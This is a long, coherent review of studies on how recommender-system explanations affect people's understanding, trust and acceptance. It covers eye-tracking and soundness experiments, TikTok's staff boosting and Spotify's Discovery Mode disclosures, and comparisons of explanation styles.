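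Some people don't want to be told what others like. In the film study, "unaffected by popularity" was the most common reason for disliking popularity explanations (45%), and one of the YouTube interviewees resented getting songs she disliked because other people played them. But one of Sharma and Cosley's participants ignored friends' tastes and trusted musicians with more likes because "I mostly listen to mainstream music". A single standard label won't suit both kinds of user.

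Naming friends also reveals what they like. Most of Sharma and Cosley's participants were comfortable with this, perhaps because their likes on Facebook were already visible. But one called it "a breach of privacy", and another worried that a single liked musician would misrepresent a friend's taste. Friends' names raised interest in this study, whereas friends' activity lowered trust in Sun and colleagues' fitness experiment, perhaps because people are more willing to share their taste in music than their exercise habits.

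## Does describing how the algorithm works help?

A process explanation describes how the algorithm selects or ranks items. The tennis viewer can't learn this from "because you watched" or "people who watch the same videos", which mention only their own history or other people's. Researchers have tested what people learn from a few process explanations, but they have rarely done so for the other kinds.

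### What a process explanation can contain

*Justification vs. Transparency* (2023) lists five questions people ask about an AI system: what, why, how, what if and why not. A process explanation mainly answers "how". A good one also helps people answer "what if" questions for themselves, such as what would happen if they cleared their watch history.

The table shows five things an explanation of the algorithm can describe. The example sentences are invented, and the one about evenings may not be true of any real service.

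| Part of the process | Example | What a reader could work out |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | "We look at what you watch, search for and like" | Which of their actions could change the page |
| Similarity | "We compare your viewing with that of people who watch the same videos" | Why a subject they have never watched can turn up |
| Ranking goal | "We put first the videos we expect you to watch longest" | That lingering on a video they dislike may bring more like it |
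| Confidence | "We are not very sure about this one" | Which suggestions to doubt |
| Context | "We suggest longer videos in the evening" | Why the page looks different the next morning |

Process explanations are easy to confuse with justifications. In *Input or Output*, Guesmi, Chatti and colleagues (2021) classify the familiar "customers who are similar to you also like" as a justification because it gives a reason for the item without revealing how the program works. Process explanations for non-experts also have to simplify, so the designer's choice of what to leave out matters.

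A process explanation can also be true of the system without explaining why a particular item was recommended. If the concert reached the home page only because of a rule that favours new videos, "we compare your viewing with other people's" would describe YouTube accurately but give the wrong reason for the concert. Process explanations go out of date, too. "We rank videos by clicks" was roughly right for YouTube in 2011 but wrong soon afterwards.

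### The same concert, explained three ways

An explanation that credits the algorithm can be local, global or joint:

- **Local:** "Our system picked this concert because many people who watch your tennis videos watched it to the end."
- **Global:** "Our system compares your viewing with other people's and ranks videos by how long it expects you to watch."
- **Joint:** "Our system compares your viewing with other people's and ranks videos by how long it expects you to watch. Many people who watch your tennis videos watched this concert to the end, so it came out near the top."

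The local version leaves out the general rule, and readers of the global version cannot tell whether tennis or a cookery video led to the jazz recommendation. The joint version includes both the rule and what led to the recommendation, with the concert as an example of the rule.

### An experiment that tracked people's eyes

*When recommendations are explainable* (Wang, Boerman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this combination helps, using a film recommender in a laboratory experiment with 277 people in the Netherlands. Six groups saw local, global or joint explanations, either as text alone or as illustrated text. A seventh group saw no explanation.

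One joint explanation said that AI algorithms had compared the film's features with the user's profile data, and that "this sci-fi movie has a 75% fit with your profile". It therefore credited the algorithm and the user's profile, but not other users or the company.

An eye tracker recorded how long each person looked at the explanation. The researchers also measured perceived understanding, objective understanding, trust, and attitude (how favourably people viewed the system overall).

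Joint explanations produced better understanding of both kinds than local or global ones. Text-only joint explanations also led to gains in trust and attitude, which Wang calls "modest but significant" in the dissertation that includes the experiment. These gains disappeared when the explanations had illustrations. The researchers found no evidence that local explanations did better or worse than global ones.

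A global explanation, which only describes how the system works, did no better on its own than a reason for one film. The description seems to help when it comes with a specific case. A follow-up experiment on news also found better understanding with joint explanations than with none, but it didn't test either type alone.

But the groups were fairly small. If they were equal in size, each had about 40 people, so about 80 saw each scope, local or global, across the two formats. A comparison between two groups of 80 has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.44 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The study could easily have missed a modest difference between local and global explanations. Effects that reach significance in small samples also tend to be overestimated, so the real gain in trust may be smaller than the measured one.

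### What people gained by looking longer

The eye tracker showed that people looked at joint explanations for longer than at local or global ones, and people who looked longer understood more. In the researchers' statistical model, this extra attention accounted for part of the joint explanations' advantage in understanding. It did not account for the gains in trust and attitude, since people who looked longer didn't trust the system more.

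This fits the common-sense view that people have to read an explanation to learn from it. But the researchers randomly assigned the explanations and let people choose how long to look at them, so someone curious about technology might both read longer and score higher. A joint explanation also contains more information, so people may look at it longer because it takes longer to read. Comparing a joint explanation with a local one of the same length could separate the benefit of combining scopes from the benefit of extra information.

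The illustrations did not obviously distract people. Participants spent about as long on illustrated explanations as on plain ones, and the slight extra attention they gave to graphics did not predict better understanding. Wang suggests that pictures add mental effort when they don't fit the text closely. A diagram linking the viewer's tennis videos to the concert might work better than a mainly decorative illustration, so this result is a reason to test pictures before using them rather than to avoid them.

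### Nothing but the truth, or the whole truth?

An earlier study, *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2013), examined what a designer can safely leave out of an explanation. It divided an explanation's fidelity into soundness, which is how truthful each statement is ("nothing but the truth"), and completeness, which is how much of the system the explanation covers ("the whole truth"). "Because you watched the Wimbledon highlights" may be sound but is very incomplete. A description of the whole system that replaces the real model with a simple rule is complete but unsound.

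They built a music recommender that worked in two stages:

1. Each participant named five artists. The program searched the records of about 200,000 listeners on the music site Last.fm for the 15 whose tastes were closest, and used their listening to recommend 20 artists.
2. The program took the 25 most popular songs by each of these artists. It then ran 100 decision trees, each a set of yes-or-no tests on features such as tempo and energy, to predict which songs the participant would like. The eight songs with the most confident predictions became the playlist.

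The 17 participants were 19 to 34 years old, and none had a background in computer science. The researchers randomly gave each of them one of four sets of explanations on paper. All four sets listed the song features that the program used and gave reasons for each song and artist.

| Soundness and completeness | How the sheets explained the choice of song | Similar listeners shown | Other contents |
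|---|---|---|---|
| Both high | A sample of the 100 trees actually used | 15 | Confidence and an overview of the whole process |
| Both medium | One tree that approximated the 100 | 10 | Confidence |
| High soundness, low completeness | A sample of the 100 trees actually used | 5 | None |
| Low soundness, high completeness | A rule based on a single feature | 15 | Confidence and an overview of the whole process |

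After each song, a researcher asked the participant why they thought the system had recommended it. To measure the accuracy of the participant's mental model (their picture of how the system worked), the researchers subtracted the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones and converted the result to a score from 0 to 10.

In the study by Kulesza and colleagues, people with the fullest and most truthful sheets got three of the four highest scores, while most of those with the medium version scored near the bottom. Only people in the first group correctly described how the system chose songs. The researchers had expected the medium version to be the best compromise and the fullest one to overwhelm people. Participants in general found it easier to learn which features the system used than how it used them.

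The researchers concluded that completeness matters more than soundness. People also felt that more complete explanations were worth the effort of reading. But when soundness was very low, people found the one-feature explanations more mentally demanding and lost trust in them. The researchers had designed these explanations to resemble commercial ones, such as one that attributes a film recommendation to its genre. Perhaps people noticed that a single feature could not account for the songs they heard.

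With four or five people per version, one unusually attentive participant could change the results. The score also favours people who say a lot, as long as most of it is right, and the fullest sheets gave people more to say. Participants also had a strong incentive to read, because a researcher was beside them asking about every song. The study is better evidence that people without technical training can follow a detailed explanation than that they would choose to read one.

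Its most truthful sheets would also be hard to reproduce for YouTube because YouTube's neural networks, unlike decision trees, can't be read one test at a time. A designer there could still give a fairly complete account of the inputs, similarity and ranking goal, but only an approximately sound account of why one video outscored another.

### Why accuracy matters to users

A more accurate mental model is useful if it helps people get better recommendations. In *Tell Me More?*, an earlier study by Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, a human instructor taught people how a recommender worked. As their understanding became more accurate, they controlled the system better.

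Conversely, users who misunderstand how a system learns may give feedback that makes its recommendations worse, as Cramer, Evers and colleagues (2008) note in *The effects of transparency on trust in and acceptance*. The tennis viewer might play a jazz video several times to check whether the recommendations have stopped, without realising that the system counts this as interest.

### Accepting a recommendation without trusting the system more

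Cramer and colleagues tested whether explanations increase trust. Sixty people used a recommender that suggested artworks based on their ratings of other works. One version gave no explanation, another showed the reason for each recommendation, and a third showed the system's confidence that the person would be interested.

People who read why the system had recommended a work were more willing to accept its recommendations, but did not trust the system more. Showing how certain the system was changed neither acceptance nor trust. This is a little disappointing, because a confidence rating seems the most direct way to tell people when to rely on a suggestion.

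An explanation can affect acceptance and trust differently because it helps someone decide about one item, while trusting the system means judging many recommendations, including ones they haven't seen yet. Someone may read that a painting shares a theme with one they rated highly and decide to look at it, but still have no idea how often the system gets things right.

Cramer and colleagues could have missed a moderate gain in trust because they had only about 20 people per version. An experiment of that size has a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference of 0.9 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

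Average trust may also be the wrong thing to look at. In a companion paper, *The effects of transparency on perceived and actual competence*, Cramer, Wielinga and colleagues (2008) compared how competent people thought the art recommender was with how competent it actually was for them. By one measure of performance, perceived and actual competence were related only among people who could see which concepts had led to a recommendation.

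This is close to a test of whether the explanation calibrates trust, and it seems to have done so. If people the system serves well come to rate it higher and people it serves badly come to rate it lower, the average can stay the same while both groups judge it more accurately. But perceived competence is only one part of trust, and a relationship that appears in one group but not another can be due to chance.

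### A possible path from understanding to trust

Wang proposes that explanations affect trust more indirectly. An explanation first improves people's objective understanding of the system. People who know more about the system then feel that they understand it better, and this feeling makes them trust it more and view it more favourably.

If each step is roughly linear, the effect on trust through this path is the product of three numbers:

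$$\text{indirect effect} = a \times b \times c$$

Here $a$ is how much the explanation raises objective understanding, $b$ is how much perceived understanding rises with objective understanding, and $c$ is how much trust rises with perceived understanding. Suppose, for illustration, that $a$ is 0.5 standard deviations, $b$ is 0.4 and $c$ is 0.5. Trust then rises by 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.1 standard deviations. An experiment comparing average trust with and without the explanation would need nearly 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase.

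A path like this would explain why understanding improves fairly reliably across Wang's experiments while trust improves only sometimes. The gain shrinks at each step, and something else in the explanation, such as a reminder that the system keeps a profile, could cancel out what remains.

The evidence for the path comes from an exploratory analysis, so the path is better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding. Researchers exploring data can try several arrangements of the same measurements, and some will fit well by chance. The order of the steps is also uncertain, because people who already like a system may be more willing to say they understand it, which would produce the same correlation between perceived understanding and trust.

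Researchers could test the last step by giving people a quiz about the recommender and telling a random half that they had done well. This would change how well they felt they understood the system without teaching them anything about it. If their trust also rose, perceived understanding would be a cause of trust.

If trust depends on the feeling of understanding, a fluent but false explanation could increase trust without improving objective understanding. Wang suggests that trust built on this feeling would be better calibrated, because people would be basing their judgement on what they had learned. But the experiments varied the explanations and not the quality of the recommendations, so they can't show whether people trusted a good recommender more than a bad one.

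### Do people want this much detail?

One objection to describing the algorithm is that most people open YouTube to watch something, and don't want a lesson in how it works. *Do Users Appreciate Explanations of Recommendations?* (2021) provides some evidence for this. It describes an online study in which people used versions of a film recommender that gave different types of explanation. They did not always appreciate explanations, and wanted them mainly when they were dissatisfied with the recommended films. They expected to see how well a film matched their preferences, which is closer to a reason for one recommendation than to a description of the system.

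Experience may affect this preference. *Exploring the role of local and global explanations in recommender systems* (2021) cites a study of data scientists in which novices preferred local explanations and experts preferred global ones. People with no data science training probably share the novices' preference.

*f-RecX* (Al-Hazwani, Morgenshtern et al., 2025) found that people left one in three explanations unread, and that the best length was about 20 words. This is a serious problem for the eye-tracking result, because people learned more from joint explanations partly by looking at them for longer. People in an eye-tracking laboratory, with little else to do, probably read more carefully than people choosing a film at home, so the gains in understanding may shrink considerably in everyday use.

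But people can learn from explanations they would not have asked for. The film study measured when people wanted explanations, while the eye-tracking experiment measured what they understood after seeing them, so the results don't conflict. Demand may also depend on what people can do with the information. Kulesza and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who had no direct control over a system showed very little interest in any kind of explanation. Someone who can remove a video from their history has more reason to find out whether removing it would help.

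A joint explanation can also be short, as in this 20-word example: "We compare your viewing with other people's. Many who watch your tennis videos enjoy jazz, so we suggested this concert." It leaves out the ranking goal and the system's confidence but includes a general rule and a specific case.

The rest could go behind a button. Guesmi and colleagues built an application that recommends tweets to researchers. A coloured band first shows which of the user's interests a tweet matches. Clicking "Why this tweet?" opens a chart of how closely the tweet's keywords relate to those interests, and clicking "more" opens a worked example of the algorithm's calculation. When 31 people evaluated the explanations, the effect of extra detail depended on whether it was about their own profile or the recommendation. All of them had published scientific work, so their responses are a poor guide to what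 non-experts would tolerate.

Evidence from outside recommender systems also favours this approach. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, participants who could reveal a detailed explanation step by step took in much more than those who read a summary, but reported about the same mental effort. Showing all the detail at once did not consistently help people judge the system better than a summary did. People still preferred the summaries because they felt comfortable with them, which again suggests that people may not learn most from the explanations they like best.

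A button that opens an explanation suits people who are annoyed by a recommendation, since they have a reason to press it. It does less for someone who is content with a feed full of betting videos and never wonders how it got that way. It would also make trust harder to measure on a real service. If mostly dissatisfied people open explanations, those who have read one may trust the system less on average than those who haven't, even if reading it increased their trust.

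## Does naming the company and its interests help?

A process explanation might tell the tennis viewer that YouTube ranks videos higher if it expects people to watch them longer, but not why the company wants long viewing. An organisation explanation would give that reason, because it cites the company's decisions, goals or commercial interests. Researchers seem to have tested this kind less than the others. Companies publish such explanations, but mostly as general notices that don't show whether the company's interests affected a particular recommendation.

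### What a company could disclose

At least five types of company decision can affect what people see. The sentences in the table are invented.

| Type of decision | Example | What the viewer would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of the ranking | "We put first the videos we expect you to watch longest, because longer viewing earns us more from advertising." | Why the page may suit the company better than it suits them |
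| Paid or boosted placement | "The festival paid us to show this concert to more people." | That someone with an interest in the concert helped it along |
| Data from other services | "A ticket website told us that you had looked up jazz concerts." | That what they do elsewhere affects the page |
| Staff decisions | "Our editors picked this concert for a week of live music." | That a person chose the concert |
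| Safety or legal rules | "We have left out some jazz videos that broke our rules on harmful content." | That something is missing, and why |

The first example gives a process explanation, followed by a "because" clause that states the company's motive. A designer can therefore include or omit the company's interests by adding or removing that clause.

The last row raises a practical problem because explanations usually sit beside an item, and an item that has been left out has no place for one. Spotify said in October 2026 that it had kept more than 50 million tracks it considers spam or "slop" out of its recommendations that year, according to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026). Labels on the remaining songs would not show listeners what had been left out, so a company can disclose such rules only on a general page or by giving people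 a choice about them. *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI* (Carman, 2026) reports that Spotify now lets listeners flag AI-generated songs and keep them out of their own recommendations.

### Videos that TikTok's staff boosted

In December 2022, TikTok announced a "Why this video" button for its main feed. TikTok's *Learn why a video is recommended For You* (2022) presented it as a way to give people more context about recommendations. iPhone in Canada's *TikTok Details How it Recommends Videos For You* lists the reasons the button could show: the user's own interactions, accounts they followed or might like to follow, and recent or popular posts in their region. None of these reasons mentioned a decision by TikTok's staff.

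A month later, Forbes reported that TikTok employees could pick videos by hand and push them into people's feeds until they reached a set number of views. Staff called this "heating". TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral* summarises the report, which drew on company sources and internal documents. TikTok used heating to attract influencers and brands it wanted to work with. Some employees also broke company policy by heating their own accounts or those of people they knew, and one such video got more than 3 million views.

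TikTok told Forbes that its staff boosted some videos to make feeds more varied and to introduce celebrities and new creators. It said these made up about 0.002% of the videos in For You feeds, whereas Forbes reported that boosted videos received 1% to 2% of all daily views. Both figures can be right if TikTok was counting videos and Forbes was counting views. If so, a boosted video got roughly 500 to 1,000 times as many views as an average one, and someone who watched 200 videos in a day would typically have seen two to four boosted ones. The comparison is rough, because TikTok was describing content that its US staff had approved, but it shows how a company can disclose an accurate number that makes its influence look negligible.

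The public therefore learned about heating from a news report, and TikTok confirmed it only in response. eMarketer's *TikTok heating revelation suggests the platform isnt as algorithmically driven* (2023) discussed whether heated videos could be labelled like sponsored posts. In July 2024, the US Justice Department cited heating in a court case about TikTok's Chinese ownership, arguing that China could exploit this control over the feed (Los Angeles Times, *Justice Department says TikTok collected U.S. user views on issues like abortion*, 2024). The department also said in its brief that TikTok did not disclose which posts it had heated (The Washington Times, 2024).

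Without a label, an ordinary explanation can hide the company's boost. If staff push a video until millions of people have seen it, the explanation "this video is popular in your region" may become true, but it would credit other users for popularity that the company produced.

### Songs that record labels promote on Spotify

Spotify introduced Discovery Mode in 2020. An artist or record label marks songs as priorities, and Spotify's algorithms become more likely to recommend them. Spotify charges a commission on streams of those songs only where the programme is active, with no upfront fee. Spotify's *Discovery Mode contexts* lists these places as Radio, Autoplay and several kinds of personalised mix. The programme doesn't apply to playlists that Spotify's editors compile.

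Spotify has told artists much more about its song promotion programme than it has told listeners. In a letter to two members of Congress, Spotify (2021) called detailed reporting and transparency "an integral part of our product", referring to reports that show artists and labels how the programme affected each song's streams, listeners and saves. One label saw that 14 of an artist's 33 promoted tracks had done very well, and switched the programme off for the rest. The letter doesn't discuss telling listeners which songs Spotify is promoting.

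Spotify gives listeners a general notice. *Genevieve Capolongo v Spotify* (2025), the complaint in a proposed class action, quotes an in-app notice which says that "commercial considerations may influence" recommendations and describes a tool for highlighting "priority songs". The plaintiff, a New York subscriber, objected that people could find this notice only after subscribing, in a menu within a playlist, and that it didn't identify the promoted songs. Spotify called the case "nonsense" and said that its app and website clearly disclose Discovery Mode, according to Rolling Stone India. Spotify had disclosed that the programme existed, but listeners still couldn't tell whether it had affected the song they were hearing.

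The court did not decide whether that was enough. In April 2026, Judge Koeltl sent the dispute to arbitration at Spotify's request (*Capolongo v Spotify Memorandum Opinion and Order*). He also dismissed the claims on behalf of other subscribers, because the plaintiff had accepted terms of use that ruled out class actions (Music Business Worldwide, *Spotify wins motion for arbitration in ‘payola’ lawsuit*). The Texas attorney general has begun a separate investigation into whether Spotify and other services accept bribes to promote certain artists, according to Legal Newsline.

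Spotify is now fairly direct about the programme on its public page *Understanding recommendations on Spotify*, which it updated in March 2026. The page says that Spotify charges a commission and that the artist's choice makes a recommendation more likely but doesn't guarantee it (Spotify, 2026). It also says that the cost of content, or whether Spotify can make money from it, may influence recommendations. The terms of use, as copied in ConductAtlas' *Spotify Terms and Conditions*, say more broadly that commercial considerations may influence the selection and placement of content in "any part of the Spotify Service".

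Marking each promoted song seems technically possible, since Spotify has to know which streams to charge commission on. The wording would need care because a song in the programme might have reached the listener anyway, just as removing the company's boost from the jazz concert made no difference when competition from other videos was weak. Spotify could truthfully say "The record label is promoting this song" about every song in the programme, but "You are hearing this because the record label is promoting it" would be true only if the song would not have appeared without the boost. To find out, Spotify would have to run the recommender without the boost.

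Whether the boost makes recommendations worse is also disputed. Spotify says that it recommends only songs that listeners will probably enjoy, and promotes a song less if they keep skipping it. *“Dance to my Tune!” Discovery Mode and Built-In Recommendation Bias* (2025) presents an economic model of the programme, which predicts that the service will promote the cheapest content and that listeners will get a worse selection. This theoretical result depends on the model's assumptions, and Spotify has an obvious interest in defending the programme. Figures on how often people skip promoted and unpromoted songs in the same mixes would be better evidence than either.

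### The nearest experiment

Rader, Cotter and Cho (2018), in *Explanations as mechanisms for supporting algorithmic transparency*, ran an online experiment with four ways of explaining Facebook's News Feed. They wanted to know how each would affect people's beliefs and judgements about the feed:

| What the explanations were meant to help with | Result |
|---|---|
| Awareness of how the feed works | All the explanations increased it |
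| Deciding whether the feed is biased | The explanations helped |
| Deciding whether they can control what they see | The explanations helped |
| Judging whether the feed's output is correct | The explanations were less effective |
| Judging whether its behaviour is sensible and consistent | The explanations were less effective |

Helping people decide whether a feed is biased is different from making them think it is. A statement that Facebook chooses posts to keep people on the site gives readers a basis for deciding, and some may conclude that the feed is biased while others conclude that it isn't.

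The weaker results for correctness make sense if the explanations were global, because a general description of the feed can't show whether a particular post should have ranked near the top.

Rader and colleagues summarise these effects for the explanations as a group and don't isolate the effect of holding the company responsible. Their experiment is therefore the closest test of an organisation explanation, but not a direct one. Researchers could test this directly by showing two groups the same sentence about how a feed ranks posts, and adding "because longer visits earn us more from advertising" for one of them. Any difference in trust, or in whom people held responsible, would then come from mentioning the company's motive.

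### When the company's goal is to help someone else

Some company goals aren't about money. A service might promote items to benefit the people who provide them, such as musicians whom its algorithm rarely recommends. Researchers call this provider fairness. It can make recommendations slightly less suited to users, which gives them a reason to want an explanation.

For *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation*, Sonboli, Smith and colleagues (2021) interviewed 30 students aged 18 to 32 at a US university about how to explain such goals. Half were studying computing or a related subject. The researchers first asked the students how they thought recommenders worked and what fairness would mean in one. They then discussed Kiva with them, a non-profit website where people lend small sums to borrowers who lack access to ordinary credit. If Kiva's recommendations kept favouring the same sorts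 of borrowers, others might go without loans. The students considered how the site could explain a recommender designed to correct this.

Very few participants had thought about fairness to providers. After a short discussion, many said it mattered to them, but most were still unsure how it would change their own recommendations. They wanted companies to state their fairness goals but disagreed about where. One suggested an "about us" page. Several liked the idea of a single explanation for all the recommendations, with optional detail, such as why borrowers in a certain region struggled to get loans. Others discussed an explanation on each item, and one said it should be short and simply worded.

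The researchers did not measure trust, so what raised or lowered it can only be inferred from what participants said they wanted and feared. Participants most often wanted to know what the fairness goal was and why the organisation had chosen it. Several also wanted to choose between fairness and personalisation themselves. Their main worry was manipulation. One student from outside computing called fairness-based recommendations "manipulative in some sort of way" and wanted Kiva to say briefly that it had changed the recommendations, then show the whole list without singling anyone out. Sonboli and colleagues therefore recommend that explanations define the goal, give the motive for it and avoid steering people towards a choice.

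Those recommendations can conflict. "We are showing you this borrower because her region gets too few loans" states the goal and the motive but is also an appeal to lend her money. Leaving out her region would put less pressure on the lender but hide the reason for the recommendation. A general statement with a switch for turning off the fairness goal might avoid this conflict, but it would give lenders no information about any one borrower.

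These students may also have been unusually sympathetic. The researchers acknowledge that people in a face-to-face interview may say what they think the interviewer wants to hear, and that a charitable purpose makes it awkward to object. Spotify would probably get less goodwill if it explained that it earns a commission on a song.

### What happens when people know that someone paid

Experiments on sponsored recommendations come closer to that commercial case. The complaint in *Genevieve Capolongo v Spotify* cites several as evidence that listeners would have cared about Discovery Mode. It summarises a 2013 study by Joeran Beel, Stefan Langer and Marcel Genzmehr, on research-paper recommendations, as showing that people are less willing to accept a recommendation once they think sponsorship has biased it. It cites a 2018 study by Weiquan Wang, Jingjun Xu and May Wang, on online recommendation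 agents, for a similar drop in trust. The complaint explains both by "persuasion knowledge", meaning that people who recognise a message as advertising evaluate it more critically.

These studies may not represent the whole literature, because the plaintiff's lawyers chose them to support her case. A sponsored research paper is also different from a song the algorithm had already predicted the listener might like. Still, the direction of the studies' results is plausible, and it fits the disappointment about paid placement that people expressed in the 2019 YouTube interviews.

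A fall in acceptance can be a good result. Suppose a service recommends 100 songs, of which it is promoting 10, and a listener would enjoy 60% of the ordinary songs but only 40% of the promoted ones. These figures are invented. With a label on each promoted song, the listener can expect to enjoy 60% of one group and 40% of the other, and both expectations would be right. With only a general notice that payment may influence recommendations, the best they can do is apply the average to every song:

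$$0.9 \times 60\% + 0.1 \times 40\% = 58\%$$

That is 18 points too high for the promoted songs and 2 points too low for the rest. If the notice alarmed the listener so much that they expected to enjoy only 40% of all the songs, they would underrate 90 good recommendations by 20 points each.

Whether disclosure labels help listeners depends on how good the promoted songs are. If listeners enjoy them as much as other songs, as Spotify says, labels that lowered acceptance would put people off songs they would have liked. To test whether they do, an experiment would have to measure how much people enjoy the songs when they don't know which ones are promoted.

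### Should companies disclose their interests even if trust falls?

Disclosure makes explanations more accurate. If a company's boost puts a song in someone's mix, "because you listened to similar artists" leaves out a cause that only the company knows. Disclosure also lets people hold the company to account. Users, artists and regulators could not object to TikTok employees heating their friends' videos until they knew that heating existed. If people trusted the feed because they assumed nobody at the company was choosing videos by hand, some loss of trust after the Forbes report was justified.

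Saying nothing doesn't prevent suspicion either. In 2024, a rumour spread that Sabrina Carpenter's record label had made a deal with Spotify to play her song "Espresso" to everyone. According to the complaint against Spotify, people listening to reggaeton, post-punk or hip-hop reported that her songs kept coming up. The complaint doesn't show that the deal existed. A general notice about commercial considerations couldn't have confirmed or refuted the rumour, and might well have encouraged it.

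This is also the main argument against organisation explanations. "Commercial considerations may influence our recommendations" gives people a reason to doubt every item without helping them work out which doubts are right. They may become cynical about a service that mostly serves them well, or get used to the sentence and ignore it. Stating the ranking goal has the same weakness as any global explanation, since it can't explain why the page offers the tennis viewer jazz and not cookery.

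Another objection is that companies can use these explanations as public relations. They choose the wording, and outsiders can rarely check it. Spotify states near the top of its page that most listeners name personalisation as their favourite feature, and leaves commercial considerations to the end. It says that it "prioritises listener satisfaction", but doesn't explain how it measures satisfaction or how much satisfaction it would give up for a cheaper song. In its 2021 letter, Spotify assured Congress that Discovery Mode would not influence the "vast majority of streams". But most of those streams came from parts of the service where the programme didn't operate, so the assurance gives little information about what someone who mainly listens to Radio would hear.

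*Explanations as governance* asks who should have to explain what, and to whom, on platforms. That question is useful here because these objections apply more to some disclosures than to others. Notices about the whole service can be vague and arouse general suspicion. A label that appears only on promoted songs or boosted videos mostly avoids both problems, and someone could check it against payment or staff records. The ranking goal and the safety rules apply to everything, so they belong on a general page, where a specific claim such as "we rank songs by how likely you are to finish them" would be more useful than a promise to satisfy listeners. None of the studies described here tested this combination, and a company could still leave awkward cases unlabelled.

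Labelling some items would also change what people infer about the others. The tennis viewer who suspects that the festival paid for the jazz concert could take the lack of a label as evidence that it didn't. That inference would be sound only if YouTube labelled every recommendation that someone had paid for.

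## Which explanation types do best when tested against each other?

Many of the experiments described so far compared one type of explanation with no explanation, or with another version of the same type. A designer choosing between "because you watched the Wimbledon highlights" and "people who watch the same tennis videos also watch this" needs studies that compare different types. Researchers have run several, but the type that does best varies from study to study, partly because the studies measured different things.

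### Helping people judge the item

Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney's *Explaining Recommendations* (2005) set out to separate persuading people from informing them. They used LIBRA, a book recommender that drew on both readers' ratings and the text of book descriptions, and compared three styles of explanation:

- The keyword style listed the words in a book's description that best matched books the reader had liked. It credits the current user's tastes, by way of the book's content.
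- The influence style listed the books in the reader's own ratings that had most affected the recommendation, so it credits the current user.
- The neighbour style showed a bar chart of the ratings that similar readers had given the book, so it credits other users.

The 34 participants, mostly students, first rated a few books so that LIBRA could recommend another. They saw the explanations for that recommendation one at a time, in random order, without the book's title or author. After each explanation, they rated from 1 to 5 how much they expected to like the book. They then read its Amazon page, since reading the whole book would have taken too long, and rated the book again.

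The average difference between the two ratings was about zero with the keyword and influence styles, but people overrated the books by about 0.4 points with the neighbour style.

Bilgic and Mooney also checked whether people who rated a book higher based on the explanation rated it higher later. They did to some extent with keywords, but with the influence list the relationship was too weak to be statistically significant. The list therefore led to accurate ratings on average, but didn't clearly help people tell a good book from a bad one. The later ratings are an imperfect standard, because people gave them after seeing the book's Amazon page, which is meant to sell the book.

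Bilgic and Mooney had predicted that the neighbour style, which charts similar readers' ratings, would lead people to overestimate how much they would like a book. LIBRA recommended a book only if similar readers had rated it highly, so the tallest bars on the chart are nearly always at four and five stars. The chart therefore looks much the same whether the reader will love the book or give up on it. A reader shown a keyword such as "vampires" can disagree that it is a reason to read the book.

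Picking the top-rated books also makes the chart too optimistic. Suppose the neighbours' average rating $n$ equals the reader's own eventual rating $t$ plus a random error, and that both follow bell curves and are independent. If $\mu$ is the average rating of all books, and $\sigma_t^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of the reader's ratings and of the error, then the rating to expect from the reader is:

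$$E[t \mid n] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_e^2}\,(n - \mu)$$

To take an invented example, if the average rating is 3, the variances are equal and the neighbours rate a book 4.6, the reader should expect to give it 3.8. The problem is general. Some books reach the top of the list because the neighbours happened to like them more than the reader would, and a reader who takes the chart at face value will, on average, be disappointed by those books.

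Of the three styles Bilgic and Mooney compared, the neighbour style looked best on the first ratings, but not once later ratings were included. Herlocker and colleagues collected only first ratings in their MovieLens experiment, and a histogram of similar users' ratings did best. In a 2011 paper on tag clouds, Gedikli et al. also concluded that neighbour explanations are good at promoting items but make their quality harder to judge.

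The 2014 film study by Gedikli, Jannach and Ge supports this, because rating counts, which credit other users, oversold films the most. Tag clouds were more accurate. The plain tag cloud only describes the film, so it credits none of the four actors. The personalised version also used colour to mark which features the current user tended to like or dislike, so it partly credits that user.

The tag clouds also did well on perceived transparency and satisfaction, even though they took longer to read. Later summaries differ on which tag cloud seemed more transparent. Nunes and Jannach (2020) say it was the personalised one, while Pigi Kouki and colleagues (2019) say it was the non-personalised one. The first account is probably more reliable, because Jannach worked on the original study. The difference matters here because, if the personalised cloud did seem more transparent, mentioning the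 user's tastes helped more than describing the film alone.

*Fuzzy synthetic method for evaluating explanations in recommender systems*, a newer comparison with 147 responses, also found that the quickest explanation was the least accurate. An explanation labelled "Avg", apparently an item's average rating, led people to overrate items by 0.30 points on a five-point scale. The gap was close to zero for explanations based on the item's content (−0.02) or the user's context (−0.01). People took 4.78 seconds to give a rating with "Avg" and 8.25 seconds with the context explanation.

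### Seven reasons to listen to U2

Kouki, Schaffer and colleagues (2019), in *Personalized Explanations for Hybrid Recommender Systems*, asked which explanations people find persuasive. They recruited 198 people with Last.fm accounts and built a hybrid recommender, which combines several sources of data. It used rules, such as the rule that people will listen to artists whose audience overlaps with that of artists they already play. The program turned each rule that supported a recommendation into a sentence, but the sentence didn't show how much the rule had contributed to the recommendation.

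Participants saw one recommended artist with up to seven explanations, shown one at a time, and rated how persuasive each was. The table paraphrases the paper's example.

| Reason for recommending U2 | Actor credited | Persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
| People who listen to AC/DC, an artist in your profile, also listen to U2 | Current user and other users | Higher |
| Last.fm's data shows that U2 is similar to Coldplay, an artist in your profile | Current user, and loosely the algorithm | Higher |
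| U2 has similar tags to the Beatles, an artist in your profile | Current user | Higher |
| U2 has the tag "rock", which is in your profile | Current user | Lower |
| Aren, a user with similar tastes, listens to U2 | Other users | Lower |
| Your friend Cindy likes U2 | Other users | Lower |
| U2 has millions of listeners | Other users | Lower |

Each of the three reasons marked "higher" beat all four of the others by a statistically significant margin. Kouki and colleagues conclude that people prefer explanations about items to explanations about people. All three name an artist the participant already listened to, and a familiar example seems to help whether or not the sentence also mentions other people. The result doesn't show that own-history explanations beat peer explanations, because the AC/DC sentence, one of the three, also credits other listeners, and the "rock" sentence cites the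 user's profile but did worse.

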